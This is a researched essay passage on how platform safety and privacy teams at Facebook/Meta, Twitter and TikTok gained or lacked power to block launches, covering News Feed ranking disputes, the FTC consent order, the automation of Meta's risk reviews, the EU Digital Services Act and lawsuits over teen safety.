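Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice, and time spent on Facebook did fall, as he had predicted. But internal memos show that the company was also worried about a decline in comments and original posts. The change slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. Data scientists began to find problems after the launch. In the summer of 2018, many users said in surveys that their feeds had got worse, and researchers later found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. In April 2019, researchers reported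 that a Polish party's social media staff estimated that the algorithm had led them to increase the share of negative posts from 50% to 80%.

Integrity staff concentrated on a component called downstream MSI. When ranking a post, Facebook predicted how the person seeing it would react and also how people further along the chain of reshares would. One of the company's data scientists wrote the score in simplified form as

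V = γ₁ × upstream + γ₂ × downstream

where upstream is the response expected from the viewer, downstream is the response expected from those the post reaches afterwards, and the two γ terms are weights. Reducing γ₂ gives less of a boost to posts that people are likely to pass on many times. Early tests showed that doing this for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020.

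In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed to Zuckerberg that Facebook extend the change to other subjects. She told colleagues in a memo that "Mark doesn't think we could go broad". He was open to testing it, she wrote, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Under that rule, whether a safety change can launch depends only on how much it reduces MSI, however large or small its benefit. Zuckerberg did not apply the rule everywhere, since Facebook had already accepted such a tradeoff for civic and health posts and in some countries, such as Ethiopia and Myanmar.

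He may also have had better reasons for caution than the memo suggests. The data scientist who wrote down the formula argued that, for the same loss of engagement, Facebook could remove more harmful posts by improving the systems that predict which posts are bad than by cutting γ₂. He also believed that the company still judged experiments on total engagement, including the downstream part, so an engineer could win approval for a launch by finding a new signal that brought the demoted clickbait back.

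Later that year, Facebook also changed an algorithm that had successfully demoted harmful posts in tests but made people open Facebook less often, according to Input's summary of a November 2020 *New York Times* report. The version it launched used lighter demotions and covered more posts. Employees told the newspaper that executives had rejected other ideas because of their effect on right-wing publishers and on profits. Rosen denied this and said, for example, that a feature to notify people who had shared false information had not worked well.

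### Policy staff and ranking changes

Fear of losing engagement explains only some of these refusals. In December 2020 a departing data scientist posted an internal memo, *Political Influences on Content Policy*. He wrote that significant launches in News Feed, Facebook's news product and its recommendations all went through a review that included the public policy team, which also handled lobbying. The team considered the effect on politicians and major news sources, and often blocked changes that could harm powerful ones. In July 2020, for example, it rejected a set of changes to group recommendations, writing that some producers would lose reach, complain of bias and draw attention to the company during the election.

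Two leaked documents support the general pattern. *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, 2022) describes an August 2019 post about an update to favour news sources that users had rated as trustworthy. According to the post, Facebook dropped the update to avoid claims of "perceived anti-conservative bias". In August 2020 public relations staff and News Feed's policy team seem to have rejected a proposal to stop adding highly partisan pages to people's feeds. Facebook denied to the reporters that it had built any News Feed change and then withheld it because of the effect on one political party. The documents record what employees believed about their managers' motives, so they are weaker evidence than a written reason like the one from July.

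The policy team's refusal in July only briefly blocked the proposal to stop recommending political groups, according to BuzzFeed News, which reported on the same memo. Facebook stopped recommending them before the election. By then, its researchers had found about 70% of the 100 most active civic groups in the United States unfit for recommendation because of problems such as hate, misinformation and bullying, according to an internal presentation.

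The memo called for a firewall between the staff who write and enforce content rules and the staff who deal with governments, like the one between a newspaper's editors and its business side. Colleagues raised fair objections. One worried that ignoring politicians could hasten a company's end and, with it, the end of whatever good the company did. Another thought that Facebook already removed too much speech.

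A third colleague pointed out that Twitter already kept the two functions in separate reporting lines. In at least one case, this separation did not make Twitter's safety staff bolder. Investigators for the House committee on the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol described in Just Security how Del Harvey, who led Twitter's trust and safety work, handled a proposed policy against violent speech. Staff concluded that she wanted to avoid a controversial crackdown on right-wing users. During the attack, her team used parts of the proposal to remove a rush of violent tweets.

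Committee staff drew a similar lesson about the whole industry in an unpublished draft, *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol* (2023), which also covers Facebook and YouTube. According to KTVZ, they found that fear of reprisals and accusations of censorship from the political right had compromised the platforms' decisions. If they are right, a firewall alone would not have been enough, because a head of safety can anticipate a politician's anger even when no lobbyist is involved in the decision.

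### The 2020 election and Civic Integrity

For the 2020 American election, Facebook temporarily accepted trade-offs it had usually refused, using emergency steps it called "break glass" measures. It restricted political advertising and stopped recommending political groups, and its subsidiary Instagram removed the "recent" tab from hashtag pages for American users, as The Markup (2020) reported. Facebook also limited the spread of live videos that its systems flagged as possibly related to the election.

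*Our Position on Polarization and Elections* (2021), an internal Facebook note to staff, compared these measures to closing every road in a town because of a threat in one neighbourhood. Much of the content they held back broke no rules. Haugen disagreed that the measures were censorship, since many of them, such as the choice between boosting live video by a factor of 600 or 60, had nothing to do with what a post said.

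After the vote, some employees asked to keep the calmer feed that the measures had produced. Rosen told reporters that there had "never been a plan to make these permanent", according to the *New York Times* text on Election Law Blog. Facebook says that it relaxed the measures when its data showed a return to more normal conditions, kept some until February 2021, and permanently stopped recommending civic and political groups. The policy team had blocked a similar change in July 2020.

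In early December 2020 Facebook broke up Civic Integrity, the team of roughly 300 at the center of its election work. The Information's *Facebook Splits Up Unit At Center of Contested Election Decisions* reports that the team's members joined a larger organisation, Central Integrity, under Rosen, and that its leader, Samidh Chakrabarti, was expected to look for a new role. According to Time, members of the team had followed an oath to keep people safe and defuse angry polarisation. The oath gave them a duty to the public as well as to the company, but only their own convictions enforced it.

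Facebook said that the move would spread the team's experience more widely. Monika Bickert, its head of content policy, said on television, "We didn't dissolve that team", because it had become part of a bigger one, according to a Media Matters transcript. For Haugen, the reorganisation removed the managers she trusted to take a warning seriously, though it may well have helped other integrity staff. She later worked on counterespionage and saw things that worried her about national security, but did not know how to escalate them, whereas she told Parliament that a bus driver would have had a telephone number to call.

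### Did safety teams have a veto?

In content enforcement, Facebook's safety staff could write rules and remove posts and accounts without asking a product manager. In 2020 the company removed more than 5 billion fake accounts, 30 million pieces of content under its terrorism rules and 19 million under its rules on organised hate. Even the December memo called its moderation system "a massive achievement". But Haugen said Facebook's automated systems caught only 3% to 5% of hate speech. Facebook preferred to cite the prevalence of hate speech, which it put at about 0.05% of what users saw.

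That power was weaker against prominent users and publishers. A Facebook programme called XCheck let more than 5 million prominent users skip ordinary enforcement, Haugen said, because the company had too few people to make the second check it had promised. In early 2020 the policy team had many penalties against publishers for repeated misinformation overturned, mostly for large conservative pages. In April 2019 Zuckerberg overruled his own experts on the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones, according to Political Wire's *How Facebook Went Easy On Alex Jones* (2021), which draws on BuzzFeed's reporting. Facebook banned Jones but let other users go on praising him.

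Safety staff mostly gave advice on launches, and product teams sometimes took it. The Responsible Innovation team, which Meta later disbanded, advised against a race filter in Facebook's dating service, according to PC Gamer's *Meta axes internal team responsible for asking 'are we the baddies?'* (2022). But in the ranking disputes above, no integrity team stopped a launch that a product team wanted. The policy staff came closer to having a veto. They had a sign-off that an executive could overrule, and their refusals held until Zuckerberg or a change of circumstances reversed them. Zuckerberg's decisions were final in practice because he held a majority of the shareholder votes and the board could not easily remove him.

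Safety teams had no veto, but neither did anyone else below Zuckerberg. Their larger disadvantage was that a growth change that had already launched stayed in place while integrity staff gathered evidence against it, as MSI ranking did from 2018, whereas an integrity change could not launch until every department agreed or Zuckerberg decided. The Columbia investigators had criticised NASA for making engineers prove that a flight was unsafe. Facebook's integrity staff had a harder task, because they also had to show that the remedy would have almost no downside.

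## Meta's FTC-ordered privacy reviews, 2019 to 2026

Facebook had less freedom over privacy than over its integrity work. A consent order, a binding settlement with the FTC, required it to assess the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launch. The FTC announced the settlement in July 2019, and the order took effect in April 2020. According to the FTC, the order covers WhatsApp and Instagram as well as Facebook. Twitter accepted a similar order in 2022.

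### The $5 billion settlement

In 2012 the FTC accused Facebook of telling users they could limit who saw their information while letting outside app developers collect it anyway. Facebook settled by promising to run a privacy programme and hire an independent auditor. In 2019 the Justice Department, acting for the FTC, sued the company for breaking that promise. It alleged that developers could still get data users had tried to restrict, and that Facebook had used phone numbers, which people supplied to protect their accounts, for advertising. Facebook paid $5 billion, about a month's revenue, and agreed to a stricter order that runs until at least 2040.

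The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) requires Facebook to carry out a privacy review before it introduces a new or modified product, service or practice that collects, uses or shares personal information. The review assesses the risks to the information, the safeguards against them, and whether users get enough notice and, where necessary, a chance to consent. For anything that presents a material risk, Facebook must also write a longer report, the Privacy Review Statement. The order's examples of material risk include completely new products, products for minors, and products that use health, financial or biometric data.

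In the order, "integrity" means protecting data from unauthorised destruction, corruption or falsification. Facebook's integrity teams worked on misinformation and abuse, which the order does not cover. A change to News Feed ranking might therefore need a review of how it used people's data, but not of whether it spread angrier posts.

Facebook must name one or more compliance officers to run the programme, including its chief privacy officer for product. A committee of the board must approve the choice, and the company can remove an officer only if a majority of that committee votes for it. A product executive therefore cannot dismiss the head of privacy without that vote. The reviewers who work under the officers have no such protection, because the order sets no rules on their pay, promotion or dismissal.

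The Independent Privacy Committee consists of directors who do not work for the company. Shareholders can remove a member over good-faith privacy work only with two-thirds of the votes, more than Zuckerberg controls alone. The committee meets at least four times a year, hears from management about risks, and talks to the outside assessor without managers present. It does not vote on launches. The order does not change the directors' legal duties, which they owe to the company and its shareholders even when the risk falls mainly on users.

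Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must certify to the FTC every quarter that the privacy programme complies with the order in all material respects, and once a year that the company complies with the whole order. The commissioners who approved the settlement said in a statement (FTC, 2019) that a false certification could bring personal liability, including criminal penalties. When he certifies, Zuckerberg may rely on his own knowledge, certifications from staff below him, and summaries of the reviews and of data incidents. His liability depends heavily on what his staff tell him, unlike that of an American drug executive, who can be guilty of a violation without knowing about it.

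An outside assessor examines the programme after its first six months and then every two years. Facebook chooses the assessor, but the committee and an FTC official must approve the choice. The assessor may not rely primarily on managers' assurances, and may not withhold documents from the FTC by claiming confidentiality or trade secrecy. It judges whether the programme works, but the order gives it no authority over individual products.

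### One feature through the review

Suppose Instagram wants to suggest friends to teenagers by matching phone numbers in their address books. The feature is hypothetical, but the review steps come from the FTC order.

Reviewers assess the feature before it goes live. Because it is for minors, the company must write a Privacy Review Statement describing what information Instagram will collect, how it will use, keep and share it, what it will tell teenagers, and how they will consent. The statement must also cover the risks, such as a stranger using a teenager's number to find their account, and the safeguards, such as deleting numbers that match nobody. It must list any other safeguards the company knows of but did not adopt, with the reason for each. For example, if a reviewer suggested leaving out adults' numbers and the product team refused because fewer teenagers would then find friends,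 the statement must record that.

Suppose the reviewers approve the feature on condition that Instagram deletes unmatched numbers, and it launches on 10 February. After the quarter ends on 31 March, the compliance officers send Zuckerberg and the assessor a report with the statement attached. The assessor must receive the statement at least 21 days before the privacy committee's quarterly meeting. By the middle of May, Zuckerberg signs his certification for the quarter. The FTC gets a copy of the report only if it asks. Nobody outside the company has to see the statement until weeks after teenagers start using the feature.

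The order does not specify what happens if the reviewers reject a feature. It describes the outcome of a review as a "decision or recommendation", without naming who makes it or barring an executive from overruling it. It requires the company to record the outcome for each reviewed product that it "ultimately implemented", and lists "rejected" as a possible outcome. Read literally, this allows a product to launch with a rejection on file. It also makes the records a poor guide to how often reviewers reject features, because the company need not include features that it dropped.

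An executive who launched the feature anyway would still take a legal risk. The order separately requires safeguards that control the material risks the company has identified, so launching with a known risk and no safeguard could breach it, and the Privacy Review Statement would be the evidence. A reviewer can raise that threat with a product manager. But the order sets no minimum level of privacy, and the company decides which safeguards are good enough. Rohit Chopra, one of the two FTC commissioners who voted against the settlement, objected in his dissent that Facebook could essentially decide for itself how far to protect privacy. The order's text supports him on the content of the decisions, though he gave less weight to the value of written reasons.

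### What the assessor found

Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021. In its public reports on the programme, Meta said that the number of staff working mainly on privacy had grown from a few hundred at the end of 2019 to more than 3,000 by the end of 2022, and that it was reviewing about 1,200 products, features and data practices a month. It reported spending $5.5 billion on the programme by early 2023 and more than $8 billion by early 2025. Like Facebook's earlier figures on safety spending, these figures don't include how many launches the reviewers delayed, changed or refused.

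The assessor was the consulting firm Protiviti, whose initial report covered the programme's first six months, from October 2020 to April 2021. The FTC's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order*, published in May 2023, quotes Protiviti's conclusion that the "key foundational elements" of an effective programme were in place, but that the gaps and weaknesses required substantial additional work and investment. The FTC's supporting findings describe the gaps in more than a thousand numbered paragraphs. Some of the gaps were in how Meta managed the data it shared with outside companies, the problem that had led to the earlier cases.

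The public cannot judge how serious most of these gaps were. The FTC redacted the published version so heavily that it is unclear what Protiviti found, according to the law firm newsletter WSGR Data Advisor (2023). The redactions cover the passage on privacy review, so there is no public evidence on whether the reviewers missed risks, wrote poor statements or came under pressure from product teams.

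In a formal answer to the FTC in April 2024, Meta argued that it had complied with the order's requirements for the programme, and that the FTC had wrongly treated gaps as proof that the programme was ineffective (Meta, 2024). That argument has some force for a report on the first six months, because a new compliance programme at a company of Meta's size will have gaps, and an assessor who reported none would be less credible. Meta also complained that the FTC had acted just before it was due to review the first full two-year assessment, which would have been a better test.

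The FTC's other evidence was about specific errors. Messenger Kids, a messaging app for children under 13, was supposed to connect children only with contacts their parents had approved. Coding errors let some children join group chats and video calls with unapproved contacts at times between June 2018 and July 2019. Facebook had also promised in April 2018 to cut off an app's access to a person's data after 90 days without use, but some apps kept receiving data until June 2020. These serious failures happened before the October 2020 deadline for setting up the new programme, so they provide little evidence about the pre-launch reviews that the order introduced. A design review could also miss this kind of fault, because the design was sound but the code did not implement it correctly.

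### The proposed pause on launches

In May 2023 the FTC proposed a much stronger restriction. Under the proposal, Meta could not release any new or modified product, service or feature until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme fully complied with the order and had no material gaps or weaknesses. The FTC also proposed barring Meta from making money from the data of users under 18.

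The pause would have given the assessor a veto, which no safety team at Facebook had. Meta's managers could not have replaced an assessor who used that veto, because removal requires a majority of the independent committee and the FTC keeps its power over who serves as assessor.

The pause would have been crude, though. The assessor would have judged the programme as a whole, so one material weakness in, say, staff training could have held up every launch, including harmless products and safety improvements. The pause would have ended once the assessor confirmed compliance, without giving anybody the power to refuse a particular product. Protiviti would also have faced heavy pressure, because Meta would have needed that one firm's signature to launch any new product. A narrower rule could have required the assessor's agreement only for products with a material risk, for which the assessor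 already receives a Privacy Review Statement.

Andy Stone, Meta's head of communications, called the proposal a "political stunt" and said the company would vigorously fight it (JD Supra, 2023). Federal law lets the FTC modify its own orders when facts have changed or the public interest requires it, but Meta has since argued that this order belongs to the federal court that approved the settlement in 2020, so only the court can modify it. Meta also argues that companies will stop settling if a regulator can later rewrite the terms. But a regulator that can never strengthen an order can do little when a company violates it except sue for penalties again.

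A district judge decided that the court had no jurisdiction over the FTC's proceedings. Meta then sued on constitutional grounds, and in March 2024 an appeals court refused to halt the FTC while that case continued. According to Mehrotra (2024), the court held that none of Meta's five arguments was likely to succeed. In January 2025 the FTC (2025) ruled that it had the power to modify consent orders, subject to Meta's other appeal.

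Meta won that appeal in May 2025. In *United States v. Facebook, Inc* (Randolph, 2025), the appeals court in Washington held that the detailed terms were part of the district court's order as well as the FTC's, so the district court had kept jurisdiction over them. The appeals court sent the case back without deciding whether the FTC may change those terms. In April 2026 the US government asked the district court to reject Meta's renewed request to stop the FTC, arguing that Meta had settled knowing that the law lets the FTC modify its orders (MLex, *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening*, 2026). The FTC's claim to this power has therefore survived a change in the president's party since the original proposal, although the current commissioners may no longer want the pause itself.

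At a hearing on 12 November 2026, Meta's lawyer told the judge that the court had exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement (Mathur-Ashton, *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*, 2026). The pause had never taken effect in the three and a half years since the FTC proposed it.

In August 2026 a federal judge approved a settlement between Meta and 29 states over harm to children and teenagers, worth about $12.2 billion over ten years, according to Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms* (2026). Meta and a committee of the states together choose an independent auditor, so the states have more influence over that choice than the FTC has over the choice of assessor. The auditor will check whether Meta makes the promised changes and will publish summaries, but will not approve new features.

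New Mexico, which stayed out of that settlement, won a $25 billion judgment in October 2026, partly over misleading statements about privacy (Hunton's *Meta Ordered to Pay New Mexico $25 Billion Fine* (2026)). Meta disputes the verdict. If it stands, Meta will owe five times the FTC's penalty, which gives the company a strong financial reason to be careful about what it tells users but gives its privacy staff no new right to refuse a launch.

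### Automating the reviews

While its lawyers were fighting the FTC, Meta changed how the reviews worked. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), an article by the American broadcaster NPR, described internal documents on a plan to automate up to 90% of all risk assessments. These included the privacy reviews and Meta's own reviews of risks such as harm to minors and the spread of misleading content. Until then, people had done nearly all of this work, and a product team could not release an update to billions of users without the risk assessors' approval.

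Under the new process, the product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and in most cases gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which identifies areas of risk and sets requirements to address them. Before launch, the team itself verifies that it has met those requirements. A person still reviews some projects, for example where the risks are new or the team wants more advice, but human review is no longer the default, and the product team decides whether to request it. Michel Protti, the chief privacy officer for product, announced the change to staff in March 2025, and Meta expanded it through April and May.

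Protti held the post that the FTC order protects from removal, and he presented the change as a way of "empowering product teams" and simplifying decisions. The order secured his independence, but it could not make him favour slow human reviews.

Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions, that human experts still handled novel and complex issues, and that it audited the automated system's decisions. There is a good case for some automation. At 1,200 reviews a month, many must concern small changes from which an experienced reviewer would learn nothing, and reviewing them takes time away from risky products. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told NPR that automated systems could cut duplicated work, although she thought people still needed to check them.

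Former staff objected mainly to the transfer of judgment to product teams. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that the company evaluates them on how quickly they launch, not primarily on privacy. He added that earlier self-assessments had sometimes become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. A former executive said that launching faster with less scrutiny would create higher risks because Meta would be less likely to prevent harm to outsiders before it started. Another former employee doubted that speed served Meta, since outsiders who scrutinized its new products regularly found problems that it should have taken more seriously.

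These objections apply however good the AI system is, because its decisions can only be as accurate as the questionnaire answers, which are written by people who want to launch. A team that does not recognise a new risk will not describe it, and so may never trigger a review by someone who would recognise it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, raised a separate concern, that automated review cannot overcome flaws in the company's own policies. It noted that Meta changed what its chatbots could say to minors only after news organisations reported sexual conversations. A human reviewer might have objected to the policy, while a system built to apply it would have approved the feature.

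Meta's documents also cast some doubt on its assurance about low-risk decisions, because they show that it was considering automation for youth risk, AI safety and integrity. (Meta handles the release of its AI models under a separate policy.) It may not have gone ahead, and some questions about young users may be routine. Meta's audits could answer the critics if it published how often they overturned an automated decision and how serious the mistakes were. But the audits would still come after the decision, and a mistake in a feature that collects sensitive data may be hard to undo.

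Users in the European Union, where Meta faces stricter regulation, kept more protection. An internal announcement said that Meta's headquarters in Ireland would continue to make decisions about products and user data in the EU.

In October 2025 Meta laid off some employees in its risk organisation, which ran the reviews. According to Business Insider, Protti told staff that the company needed fewer people in some roles because of standardised, automated controls. The cuts follow from the plan, but they also leave fewer people to take difficult cases or notice the automated system's mistakes.

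### Who held the power to refuse

Before 2025, Meta's product teams needed the reviewers' approval to launch. The FTC order required only a review and a record. Meta had added the approval requirement under its own rules, so it could drop that requirement for most products without asking a court or the FTC to change the order.

The order does not require a person to carry out each review, and it lists "new or more efficient technological or operational methods" among the reasons for Meta to adjust its programme. But Meta must still assess every product before launch and write a full statement for the risky ones, so a questionnaire that regularly missed material risks could put it in breach. The assessor and the FTC can establish whether this has happened from files that the public does not see.

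The reviewers thus had more authority than the integrity staff who tried to change News Feed. A product team had to deal with them before launch and give written reasons for refusing the safeguards they proposed. They could stop a launch while Meta kept its own rule, but the order mainly guaranteed documentation. A Qualified Person in a European drug factory has firmer authority, because the manufacturer cannot remove the signature requirement by redesigning its internal process.

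## Platform safety teams since 2021: cuts, European law and court evidence

Meta loosened its privacy reviews over several months. At Twitter, safety, privacy and security staff lost much of their influence in about two weeks, after Elon Musk bought the company on 27 October 2022.

### Twitter's paid checkmarks

A blue checkmark used to mean that Twitter had confirmed who ran an account. Musk made it part of Twitter Blue, an $8-a-month subscription, and launched the new version on 9 November. Days earlier, the trust and safety team had prepared a seven-page list of recommendations, according to Platformer's *Elon only trusts Elon*. In the first, the team warned that scammers might pay for the checkmark because the extra reach could earn them more than it cost. The team gave its highest risk label, "P0", to this and to impersonation of world leaders, advertisers and election officials.

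Subscribers did not have to prove who they were, and some soon impersonated famous people and companies, including Twitter's advertisers. One account with a paid checkmark posed as the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was now free. Twitter took about eight hours to remove it. Twitter switched off paid verification after two days, The Verge (2022) reported, and Musk told staff that it would return only with "high confidence in protecting against those significant impersonations". Twitter relaunched it in December, still without asking for proof of identity.

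The team could only advise, so an accurate written warning did not delay the launch. Many of the harms that Facebook's integrity staff worried about fell on outsiders, but impersonation also hurt Twitter, which earned most of its money from the advertisers being impersonated. Even a chief executive who cared only about the company therefore had good reason to wait. Musk may have thought he would learn more from a quick launch than from a memo, and he could switch the feature off.

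By 10 November the chief information security officer, Lea Kissner, the chief privacy officer, Damien Kieran, and the chief compliance officer, Marianne Fogarty, had all resigned. Twitter's report to the FTC on its compliance with the 2022 order was due the next day, according to The Record's *FTC tracking developments at Twitter with 'deep concern' after CISO resigns*. That order settled claims that Twitter had asked users for personal information to secure their accounts and then used it for targeted advertising.

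Ordonez and Wash (2022), in *Senior members of Twitter's privacy, security teams exit*, described an internal message in which a Twitter lawyer warned of legal repercussions if Musk did not comply with the FTC order. The Verge, citing the lawyer's note and a second employee, reported that the new legal department was asking engineers to "self-certify" that they complied with FTC rules and other privacy laws (quoted in Techdirt's *Does Twitter Have Any Employees Left Who Remember*). It is unclear how far Twitter carried this out.

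Self-certification removes the separate reviewer, as Meta's questionnaire later did for most projects. Twitter's engineers would have been certifying their own work just after the company began laying off half its employees, including a six-person team that oversaw the sharing of user data with advertisers and researchers. Few people in that position would want to delay one of the new owner's projects.

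Alex Spiro, Musk's lawyer, told staff that compliance with the order was the company's burden and "the company's liability", according to Fortune (2022). Techdirt warned that an engineer who certified a violation might face prison or a large fine. If Spiro was right, engineers had less to fear from signing, but they also lost their best argument for refusing, which is the personal risk that a flight dispatcher can cite.

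The FTC said it was watching Twitter "with deep concern" and that "no CEO or company is above the law", according to The Stack. It could punish a breach of the order but had no power to approve or refuse a launch in advance.

### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in October 2022, covers much more than privacy. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the first of those services had to comply from August 2023.

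Article 34 requires these companies to assess, at least once a year, the "systemic risks" from the design and use of their services. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and minors. A company must also make an assessment before it deploys a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. It must keep the supporting documents for at least three years and give them to the European Commission on request. Article 35 requires companies to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

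If Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act had applied in 2018, Facebook would probably have had to assess its change to News Feed ranking before launch, not only afterwards. But companies can launch without the European Commission's approval, and they make the first judgment about whether a feature's impact is likely to be critical enough to need an assessment.

Article 41 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a compliance function that is independent of the company's operations and has enough authority, resources and access to the company's management body. Its head must be an independent senior manager who reports directly to the management body and can warn it about risks. The compliance officers must make sure that the company identifies and reports its risks properly and takes measures against them. The company cannot remove the head without the management body's prior approval.

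The DSA gives the head of compliance a right to escalate and some protection against dismissal, but no power to refuse a launch. That protection is weaker than in Meta's FTC order. The DSA does not require the management body to be independent of the executives who want a launch, so the head may have to warn the same people who can approve the dismissal.

The European Commission has used the law to undo a launch. In April 2024 TikTok released TikTok Lite, a separate version of its app, in Spain and France. The Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* describes how the app's rewards programme gave users points for watching videos, liking posts, following creators and inviting friends. Users could exchange the points for vouchers. A scheme that rewards people for continuing to watch needs an assessment for compulsive use, particularly among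 teenagers. TikTok had neither made the required assessment nor sent the Commission a report before launch, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *TikTok to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite rewards programme from the EU*.

The Commission opened proceedings on 22 April, and TikTok suspended the programme almost immediately. On 5 August the Commission accepted TikTok's binding promise to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch a substitute that got round the withdrawal. Breaking that promise would breach the DSA and could lead to a fine. The case took 105 days, according to EU Reporter (2024), far less time than the FTC has spent trying to tighten Meta's order.

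TikTok Lite was an easy case, however, because TikTok gave up little by withdrawing a programme that was weeks old, ran in two countries and was separate from the main app. The Commission closed the case without ruling that TikTok had broken the law. It is also unclear whether TikTok's compliance staff asked for an assessment and were overruled, or did not hear about the programme in time.

### Private accounts for teenagers

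American lawsuits have exposed more of what happens inside the companies. School districts, families and state governments have sued Meta and other social media companies over harm to young people, and their lawyers obtained thousands of internal documents. Many of the quotations below come from a brief the plaintiffs filed in November 2025. Their lawyers chose the passages to win a case, so the brief is better evidence that particular messages existed than of how typical they were.

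One dispute was over whether new teenage accounts on Instagram should be private, so that strangers could not see their posts without permission. After Babel's *Meta's Child Sex-Trafficking Problem*, a strongly critical article, describes the dispute using the brief. In 2019 Meta's researchers recommended making teenagers' accounts private by default, partly to prevent unwanted sexual messages. Managers asked the growth team how this would affect usage, and the team answered that it would "likely smash engagement". Meta postponed the decision.

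In 2020 staff proposed a more detailed plan called Smart Defaults. The growth team estimated that a true private default would lose Instagram 1.5 million monthly active teenagers a year. The brief also cites an estimate that it would have prevented 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in direct messages. By these estimates, Meta would have prevented about 1,300 unwanted interactions a year for each teenager it lost, though the number depends on what it counted as unwanted. Managers shelved the proposal.

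Before the brief reached the press, the Anchorage Daily News (2023) reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that leaders of the growth team had resisted automatic private accounts because they would hurt the platform's metrics. The two sides compromised on a sign-up screen where the private option was already selected but teenagers could easily switch to public. In 2021 Instagram introduced a private default for new American users under 16 and encouraged younger teenagers who already had accounts to switch. In 2024, five years after the researchers' recommendation, it began moving all teenagers into Teen Accounts, which are private by default, and users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings.

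After Babel argues that the 2021 change made little difference, citing a survey that July in which 13% of users aged 13 to 15 reported unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. The survey is a weak test of the change, because the default was new and did not automatically change existing accounts, but it does show that the problem the researchers wanted to prevent was common.

Meta says it acted throughout. Its *Beyond the Headlines* (2026) says that in 2021 it also stopped adults from starting private chats with teenagers they were not connected to. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said that 8 out of 10 young people in internal tests had accepted the private option. The company also had a reason besides growth to hesitate over limiting messages from adults, since limits could stop parents and older relatives from contacting teenagers in their own families. An internal report called that reasoning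 "less than compelling", according to a New Mexico complaint covered by Fortune (2024).

The growth team's quoted objections are about usage. The team could also have argued that teenagers who left Instagram for a rival with fewer protections would be no safer, but that would have required evidence about where they would go and how the rival would treat them.

Meta's later figures support the staff who wanted a default. Meta says 97% of users aged 13 to 15 have kept the Teen Account restrictions. By contrast, Take a Break, an optional reminder to stop scrolling, had an adoption rate of 1.8%, according to an internal document shown at a 2026 trial and reported by SBS. Most teenagers keep the settings they are given, so whether a safety feature has any effect depends largely on whether it is on by default.

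### "One-way doors"

The brief published by the plaintiffs' law firm Lieff Cabraser (2025) helps explain why these proposals failed. The team behind Take a Break could not even test it as a default for new teenagers, because managers treated it as a "one-way door", a feature Meta could not remove after launch without looking bad. The concern is reasonable, but growth experiments did not face this hurdle, because Meta could end them quietly.

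The plan to hide like counts got further, since Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, announced a test of it in 2019. Researchers found that hiding the counts made people compare themselves with others less often. Tests also showed that advertising revenue fell by 1% and time spent fell by 0.29%. Meta shelved the plan in 2020 and released it the next year as an optional setting, which 0.72% of users chose. One employee wrote that the bar for improvements in well-being was "too high to be achievable".

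George Volichenko, a data scientist on Instagram's teen well-being team from 2022 to 2023, later testified that he had been unhappy with the team's "limited freedom" to devise, test and launch features that helped. Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures* calls this the "median experience" of safety work at Meta. According to Fortune (2026), Mosseri told the court that the company launches many safety features and improves them over time, and he seemed frustrated that the states' lawyer kept returning to just one.

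### Verdicts and the $17 billion settlement

By October 2026, Meta had lost a child safety case in Los Angeles, and a New Mexico court had ordered it to pay $942 million and make its platforms safer (Los Angeles Times, *Meta hit with $25-billion penalty for misleading Facebook users about data privacy*, 2026).

A federal case brought by 29 states against Meta went to trial in August 2026. In June, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California had refused to rule for Meta without a trial, finding numerous disputes of fact (*Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). A federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post had already limited the states' unfair-design claims to appearance-altering filters, features for restricting time spent, and Instagram's multiple-accounts function, so those claims did not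 cover the delay over private accounts.

The trial ended in its second week, before Mark Zuckerberg testified. Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add safety measures to settle claims by 47 states (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, Associated Press). The judge approved the settlement the same day. Meta denied the allegations, and no jury ruled on the states' evidence.

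About $12 billion of the $17 billion is guaranteed, and the rest depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting equivalent features and making matching payments, according to News Anyway's *Meta Teen Social Media Settlement Brings Platform Overhaul and $17bn Penalty* (2026). NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) describes this condition as an apparent attempt to protect Meta if competitors do not follow. The condition addresses the growth team's fear of losing teenagers better than shelving the proposals did, because it gives rivals a reason to adopt the same protections.

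Several of the settlement's terms resemble features that Meta's staff had proposed and managers had weakened. Instagram and Facebook must hide like counts on minors' posts and silence most notifications at night and during school hours. Staff had suggested limiting notifications as early as 2017, but Meta released the feature only in 2023, as an optional setting that 0.26% of Instagram users turned on. The settlement also sets a default limit of two hours a day and blocks teenagers' access between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the restriction. Most requirements last ten years, but the time limit and night block last five unless other platforms join.

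## Google's AI Principles reviews, 2018 to 2026

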